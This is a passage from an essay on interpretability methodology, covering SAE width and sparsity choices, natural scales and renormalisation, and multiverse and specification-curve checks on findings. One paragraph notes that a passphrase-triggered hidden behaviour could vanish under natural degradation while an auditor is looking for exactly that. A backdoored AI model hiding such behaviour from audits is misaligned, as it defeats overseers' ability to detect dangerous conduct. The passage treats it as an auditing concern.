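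If there is one right setting, different criteria that each find the correct setting in toy models should also agree on a real network. It would be evidence against a single right setting if they gave widely separated settings for the same layer and more data didn't bring them closer. The existing evidence is mildly unfavourable. The best L0 on Gemma 2 2B differed between text classification and spelling, though these were tested on different types of SAE, and Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary width gives canonical units. These tools may have the wrong loss function, and a better tool might have a right setting, but that gives little help to someone choosing a setting for existing tools.

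### A setting for each task

On a more modest view, analysts should choose whatever setting works for the job. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for choosing proxy tasks where success would mean progress toward a larger goal. Researchers would judge a method by behaviour on those tasks rather than by internal measures such as reconstruction error or sparsity. The right dictionary width would then depend on the task, as the right scale for a map depends on its use.

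The reason tasks differ in what they need is mathematical. Suppose a network stores two facts as coordinates $a$ and $b$, and a tool returns $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ instead. A linear classifier can do equally well with either pair, because any weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ is also a weighted sum of the new coordinates. Steering can work too if it only needs the plane that contains both facts. But raising the first new coordinate by 1 raises both $a$ and $b$ by about 0.71, so an analyst who mistook that coordinate for a single fact and tried to edit the fact would change the other one too. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that classification needs the weakest form of identification, steering a stronger one, and editing individual pieces of knowledge the strongest.

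But they reject the idea that interpretability can be wholly pragmatic. Success on a proxy task is informative about other situations only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite the example of probes built on SAE latents, which failed when the data changed. A pragmatist can sensibly respond by adding changed data to the proxy, but a developer can't include every situation a deployed model will meet, so some account of why the method works is still valuable.

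If one setting proved best for many unrelated tasks, there would be little reason to choose settings task by task, and the best setting would seem to depend on the network itself. Probe penalties are evidence against this, since the best penalty for steering was almost always larger than the best one for detection. The pragmatic view would also be weakened if tuning a setting on proxy tasks regularly failed to improve results on the tasks they stand for.

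### Natural scales

Another possibility is that networks have natural scales, at which finer detail stops mattering, but no single right setting. *Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) starts from the claim that "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". At one extreme, a table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained language model and a leading one, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the model. At the other extreme, a complete explanation would have to include every accident of training.

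Explaining everything that helps the network perform would not settle the matter, because memorising a single training example also helps a little. Judging performance only on new text doesn't solve the problem either. If fans post a quotation from an obscure story a few dozen times, it may appear in both the training and the test data, so a circuit that memorises it counts as useful on both.

Vaintrob defines the natural scale of a network as the gap between its loss and that of a much stronger model, and treats this existing shortfall as the network's own level of noise. If the losses are 3.0 and 2.6, the gap is 0.4, and a behaviour counts as general rather than memorised if it survives when an analyst degrades the network to a loss of about 3.4. The standard theory of learning coefficients works at a scale of about $(\log n)/n$ for $n$ training examples, which is roughly the gain from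 memorising one example. With a million examples, this is 0.000014, almost 30,000 times finer than a gap of 0.4.

The way of degrading the network matters too. Earlier training checkpoints have a higher loss, but networks often learn less general behaviours first. Vaintrob instead proposes a "natural degradation", which samples parameters near the trained ones by the same kind of random walk that LLC estimators use. Leaving aside the localising pull, the walk visits parameters with loss $L$ in proportion to $e^{-L/t}$, where the temperature $t$ is $1/(n\beta)$. Suppose a circuit lowers the loss by $u$ and is present in only a small fraction $e^{-c}$ of the nearby parameter space. The odds of finding it intact are then about

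$$e^{-c}\times e^{u/t} = e^{\,u/t-c},$$

so the circuit tends to survive as long as $u/c$ is greater than $t$.

Raising the temperature therefore first removes the circuits that reduce the loss least relative to their complexity. A grammatical rule with $u = 0.01$ and $c = 100$ remains until $t$ reaches about 0.0001. A memorised quotation with the same complexity and $u = 0.000001$ disappears at a temperature 10,000 times lower. In a real network, circuits overlap and depend on one another, so the order of removal will be less regular.

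Analysts can test a finding over a range of temperatures, and the higher the temperature at which it persists, the more general it is in Vaintrob's sense. One proposed experiment would test the claim that a transformer's late layers only process information that earlier layers have already gathered. Researchers have tested this claim by copying activations from one prompt to another, which always disturbs the network somewhat. If copying at late layers left the network with the same loss as some naturally degraded version of it, Vaintrob would take this as strong evidence for the claim at that scale.

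The intuition behind the proposal comes from physics. Heating hydrogen gas breaks up the molecules long before it destroys the atoms, because the forces holding them together are overcome at very different temperatures. In replies to readers, Vaintrob accepted that networks probably lack such wide separations, so heating them would only partly switch off most unwanted behaviours. Vaintrob also said that the natural scale is much too fine for most current experiments, which explain far less of a network's performance.

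*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob, 2026) develops the idea into a research agenda. It draws on renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to describe a system at successively coarser resolutions. Each step averages out the finest details, then rewrites the remaining description so that it still gives the right large-scale measurements.

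The agenda distinguishes an implicit cutoff, the finest structure that a network has learned, from the explicit cutoff that a tool imposes through settings such as dictionary width or sparsity. The tool's cutoff may be coarser than the network's, but a tool set to resolve finer structure than the network has learned would produce artefacts. Greenspan and colleagues think the splitting of a "scientist" latent into latents for Einstein and Turing in a wider SAE resembles a change of resolution, but they doubt that any single setting is the right way to control resolution.

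Their central requirement, which they call separation of scales, is that for a given coarse description, changing only the discarded details must not alter a chosen measurement by more than a known amount ε. The rippled line meets this requirement because removing the ripple changes the measured slope by at most $0.1/h$, where $h$ is the window's half-width. At a half-width of 10, that is 0.01. The slope also has two plateaus, near 6 for very narrow windows and near 1 for wide ones, where the exact width hardly matters. If the line had endless further ripples, each ten times finer and ten times shallower than the last, every tenfold narrowing of the window would add about 5 to the slope, which would never level off.

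Networks may be more like the line with endless ripples. Michaud and colleagues modelled concept frequency as a power law. With their value of α = 0.5, the concepts after the 100 most common make up about 8% of occurrences, and those after the 10,000 most common make up 0.8%. An analyst could bound how often any cutoff would leave something out, but no cutoff would stand out as natural. Error bounds of the kind Greenspan and colleagues want are therefore possible without natural scales, so the argument for natural scales also needs evidence of a plateau.

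If results drifted steadily with every measure of scale that researchers tried, that would count against natural scales. A failure with one measure would not be enough. Greenspan and colleagues list several possible reasons for such a failure:

- The researchers ordered the details along the wrong scale.
- They put the cutoff in the wrong place.
- They misjudged how much detail the computation needs.
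- They discarded a feature that shrinks at coarser resolutions but still controls large-scale behaviour.

These explanations are reasonable, but together they make the general idea hard to refute. A specific scheme is much easier to test. Once its proponents state the cutoff, the measurement and ε, a critic can refute it by finding one change to the discarded details that moves the measurement by more than ε.

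Discarding a feature that matters is especially serious for safety. A hidden behaviour that only one passphrase triggers has almost no effect on average loss, so natural degradation would tend to remove it early, along with the memorised quotations. But an auditor may be looking for exactly that behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues allow for this by making relevance depend on the measurement, which could be a test for dangerous behaviour instead of average loss. The scale at which detail stops mattering then depends partly on what the analyst wants to know, as the pragmatic view implies.

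## Testing whether a finding survives a change of settings

Suppose a researcher reports that linear probes detect sarcasm better from a model's tenth layer than from its fifth. The claim is about an ordering, so both accuracies can change with the settings as long as the tenth layer stays ahead. The researcher could test this as follows:

1. Write down the claim, what has to stay the same, and over what range of settings.
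2. List the defensible options for each setting, and fix the list before seeing any results.
3. Sort the settings into target settings, such as the penalty relative to the probe's average error, and estimation settings, such as the number of training examples.
4. Run every combination with several random seeds.
5. Compare the differences between settings with the differences between seeds at a single setting.
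6. Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, to see whether the finding appears even when the network has learned nothing.

Psychologists and other social scientists developed much of this procedure after many published findings had failed to replicate.

### Running every reasonable analysis

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes that researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. The paper varies only the data preparation, but later multiverse analyses also vary the statistical model.

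Their example was a pair of studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013) on fertility, religion and politics. In the second study, of 502 women, those at a fertile point in their cycle were more likely to prefer Barack Obama if they were single and Mitt Romney if they were in a relationship. The p-value, which is the probability of a pattern at least that strong if no such effect exists, was 0.004. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

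Turning the women's answers into data required five choices. There were five ways to separate fertile from less fertile days, three ways to estimate when the next period would start, and three ways to decide who counted as single. There were also three rules for excluding irregular cycles and two for excluding women unsure of their dates. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 specifications. In 60 of them, one step used the cycle length a woman reported and another used the length computed from her dates. Steegen et al. dropped these as inconsistent, which left 210.

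The voting result was significant in 46% of the 210 analyses. A result on religiosity from the first study, published with a p-value of 0.012, was significant in only 7 of 120 analyses. Steegen et al. concluded that readers should reserve judgment unless someone can give good reasons for preferring certain choices.

They also looked for the choices that mattered most. For social attitudes, the result depended heavily on whether women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" were counted as single or committed. Counting them as single, as the original study did, gave a significant result in nearly every specification, while counting them as committed never did. By the limit test this is a target setting, because the two groupings compare different sets of women and could disagree however many women took part. A clearer question would have removed the choice and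 cut the number of specifications to 70.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a similar method in *Specification curve analysis*, which sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the options that produced each one. They applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) recount in *IPMAN* that, across 1,728 specifications, the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

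Researchers can also test all the results in a specification curve together. The specifications aren't separate experiments because they use the same data, so a chance pattern that makes one significant will often make many others significant too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models!* describes a study of birth order and personality in which about 10% of specifications were significant. The researchers shuffled the birth orders among the participants 500 times, which removes any real effect, and compared the actual curve with the shuffled ones. If shuffled data often produce 10% or more, the real result is unremarkable. The test can also use the median effect, according to HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide to the method.

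Someone studying probes can shuffle the labels in the same way and rerun every specification. A sparse autoencoder has no labels to shuffle, so an untrained network is a more natural comparison.

### Choices that are not interchangeable

A multiverse analysis makes sense only if its specifications are reasonable ways of answering the same question. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) therefore divide an analyst's choices into three types. Options are equivalent if they measure the same effect about equally well, non-equivalent if there is good reason to think they don't, and uncertain if the analyst can't tell. Only equivalent options belong in the same multiverse. Analysts should examine uncertain ones separately and treat the results as exploratory.

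This division doesn't quite match the one between target and estimation settings. Options for a target setting are non-equivalent because they measure different things, but options for an estimation setting can also be non-equivalent if one is much less accurate. For example, the result from a sampler that stops after too few steps shouldn't count as evidence that a learning-coefficient estimate is fragile, and the analyst should leave it out.

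Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated a study of whether inflammation causes depression and set the true direct effect to 0.20. They combined 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median estimate across all 1,216 combinations was 0.01, which would suggest that inflammation has no effect.

Much of the problem came from fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so controlling for it distorts the estimate. But a researcher who didn't know this might think that inflammation causes fatigue, which then causes depression, in which case controlling for fatigue would be correct. Del Giudice and Gangestad analyzed these two possibilities separately and removed the poorly justified options, leaving two groups of six specifications. The median effect was 0.15 in the first group and −0.02 in the second, with little variation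 within either. The data alone could not show which group was right, but the analyst now knew to investigate whether fatigue was a cause or an effect of depression.

Pooling can hide the same kind of structure in interpretability. Suppose an analyst runs 40 specifications on each of two networks to find out whether a circuit lies mainly in the early or late layers. Half of the specifications measure sufficiency and half measure comprehensiveness.

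| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: early, late | 18, 2 | 10, 10 |
| Comprehensiveness: early, late | 2, 18 | 10, 10 |
| Disagreement among all pairs | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Disagreement among pairs with the same metric | 18.9% | 52.6% |
| Disagreement among pairs with different metrics | 82.0% | 50.0% |

In each network, 400 of the 780 pairs of specifications disagree. In network A, most of the disagreement comes from asking two different questions, each of which has a fairly consistent answer. In network B, specifications that use the same metric still disagree, so something else must be causing the variation. The analyst has to group specifications by the definitions of their targets, because grouping them by their answers could reduce the disagreement within groups to zero.

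In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study of German politicians' language, which had found that members of left-leaning parties more often expressed "communion", a trait that includes warmth and cooperation. Half of their 960 specifications fitted a linear regression to party averages, and half fitted a model that kept individual sentences grouped by speaker and party. The two models estimate different quantities, so averaging their results would have made no sense, and the researchers plotted them separately. Most estimates in both plots pointed in the same direction as the original finding.

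Averaging across a target setting can even produce a result that no single analysis supports. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic classifiers to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 strengths of the squared penalty. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. A penalty rotates a probe's direction in much the same way.

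Bensmail then simulated researchers who average the genes' importance over a range of penalties and list the top 50. For 43 of the 50 simulated researchers, the list combined genes from the two ends of the range more fully than any single model they had fitted. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, but it appeared in none of the 50 lists. Even after averaging, the model that a list most resembled depended on where the researcher had centred the range.

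Pooling is still appropriate for some purposes. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that a critic may want to include different targets if researchers could plausibly have switched between them. Mahale's pooled disagreement rate, for example, estimates how often analysts would file incompatible statements if nobody told them which target to use, but not how reliably they could answer a more specific question.

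### Settings, seeds and untrained networks

The number of runs an analyst needs at each setting depends on how much the results vary between seeds. Suppose SAEs of two widths score 0.62 and 0.70 on some test, and the scores at each width have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. With one run per width, the difference of 0.08 has a standard error of 0.07, so it could easily be noise. If the averages of ten runs per width differed by the same amount, the standard error would be 0.022, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

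A real difference between settings can still come from estimation error, such as the bias from a sampler's step size, so the analyst also needs the limit test.

Analysts also want to know which settings cause the variation. Many fit a regression that predicts the result from the settings, but this can miss settings that matter only in combination. Suppose a search finds an early-layer circuit when it uses zero ablation with metric A or mean ablation with metric B, and a late-layer circuit with the other two combinations. An additive regression would show no effect of either setting, because each ablation value and each metric gives an early-layer circuit half the time, even though changing either setting alone always changes the result.

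Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, avoid this problem by comparing runs that differ in only one setting. If $f(j,b)$ is the result with option $j$ for that setting and the combination $b$ of all the others, one version of their measure is

$$\text{importance} = \operatorname{mean}_{b}\left[\operatorname{variance}_{j} f(j,b)\right].$$

Coding "early" as 1 and "late" as 0 gives both settings in the example an importance of 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no result. Using the largest variance instead of the mean would identify settings that usually have no effect but occasionally have a large one.

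The last step tests whether the finding depends on what the network has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing probes with others trained on random representations. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, so its probes may do better than chance. The useful measure is therefore the difference in probe performance between the trained and untrained networks.

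The difference between a probe's accuracy on a trained network and on an untrained one can also depend on the settings. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on the trained network and 60% on the untrained one, while a larger probe scores 97% and 95%. The larger probe is more accurate, but it provides much less evidence that training created the representation, so the analyst should repeat the control at every setting. Randomising the weights may also change the scale of the activations, so the comparison is fairer if the analyst sets the penalty relative to the activations' variance.

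If the tenth layer also scores higher than the fifth in untrained versions of the sarcasm model, the ordering is probably partly due to the architecture. If the ordering appears only after training, the network has learned something relevant, though it may not use that information to produce its outputs.

### Stability scores and disclosure rules

Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for judging interpretability methods, one of which is stability. They define it as robustness to "variables that should not affect the results", such as random seeds, small changes in hyperparameters and paraphrases of the input. For seeds, they average the similarity between the results of every pair of runs. For hyperparameters, they use

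$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{highest result} - \text{lowest result}}{\text{average result}},$$

where a lower number means a more robust finding.

This formula works reasonably well for estimation settings but can be misleading for target settings. For example, the rippled line's four slopes range from 0.04 to 6.00 and average 3.20, so the sensitivity is 1.86. That looks very unstable, even though every slope is exact.

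Another problem is that the sensitivity is undefined when results with different signs average to zero. Four baselines gave the width of the 2-by-3 rectangle attributions of 3, 2, 0 and −2, for a sensitivity of 6.7. Adding a baseline of (3, 3), which gives an attribution of −3, brings the average to zero.

Barez and colleagues' definition largely avoids this objection, since a target setting should affect the result. But an analyst who applies the formula to every hyperparameter will count differences between targets as instability. They could also lower the sensitivity score by testing a narrower range of settings, without learning anything more about the network. It would be better to calculate sensitivity separately for each target, then check across targets for the kind of invariance the claim requires. For the sarcasm probes, that would mean checking whether the tenth layer has the higher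 accuracy at every penalty, even if both accuracies change.

Others want researchers to be more explicit about what their evidence can establish. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask authors to do five things:

- State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
- Name the strategy that supports the claim.
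- List the assumptions it needs in a separate section.
- Test each main assumption, show how sensitive the conclusion is to it, or say what finding would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For a circuit, one such assumption is that replacing activations doesn't switch on a parallel mechanism. A high score for the circuit doesn't show that this assumption holds, because a parallel mechanism may be producing part of the score.

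Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section listing these assumptions. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separately stating the assumptions. In a second audit of 30 papers, 19 or 26 did this, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the two coders. They again reported no dedicated sections, but these coders had seen only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. The evidence that papers lack such sections therefore comes mainly from the first audit, which had a single coder and a small, hand-picked sample.

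The proposal doesn't depend on those counts, and target settings would fit into it easily. Authors could state the ablation value and the set of prompts in the claim itself, for example by writing that a head matters "under mean ablation over these prompts". Lin and Liu acknowledge that required sections could become boilerplate, and so could a list of settings, unless authors also explain what each target setting selects.

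### The cost of running everything

The number of runs grows quickly. Five settings with three options each make 243 specifications. Ten seeds for each bring the total to 2,430 runs, and repeating everything on an untrained network doubles it to 4,860. This may be manageable for probes but not for large sparse autoencoders, which each take a long time to train. Changing one setting at a time from a standard specification would need only 11 specifications, but it would miss combinations of settings that reverse each other's effects, such as the ablation values and metrics.

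Analysts can also draw specifications at random. With a hundred draws, they can estimate the share that support a finding with a standard error of at most five percentage points, but they have about a 37% chance of missing a problem that affects only 1% of specifications. Linde, Sun and colleagues recommend concentrating on a few important choices and registering them in advance.

Some runs will fail, and leaving them out can bias the result. In the study of politicians' language, one language model failed to classify more than half of the text, and it failed more often for some parties than for others. The researchers reported the failure rates alongside their estimates. Circuit studies likewise need to report how often a search finds no circuit that meets the threshold.

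Deciding which options are defensible is harder, and adding more of them doesn't necessarily make the test more thorough. Linde, Sun and colleagues imagine calculating the average of a billion numbers a million times, leaving out a different number near the average each time. The results would agree almost perfectly, but only because the specifications are nearly identical. At the other extreme, a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications reported that findings in the field were fragile. Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, and found more stable results after removing most of them.

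The share of specifications that support a finding depends partly on how many versions of each option the analyst includes, so it isn't the probability that the finding is true. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that analysed the same three datasets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small, while the other made different choices and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and their well-being.

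Analysts can also change their minds about which specifications are defensible after seeing the results. If 60 of 100 specifications support a finding, rejecting 25 of the other 40 as unreasonable raises its support to 60 of 75, or 80%. The same problem arises with target settings, because an analyst can dismiss an unwelcome result by deciding that it answers a different question.

Registering the list and the grouping in advance makes this harder. It is also more informative than registering a single specification. Steegen et al. point out that registering only one prevents the analyst from choosing by the result but leaves the effect of other reasonable choices unknown. Some problems will appear only once the runs have started, such as a sampler that diverges at a planned step size. The analyst can then drop the setting, but should report the failed runs and justify the decision on grounds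 that would apply whatever the results.
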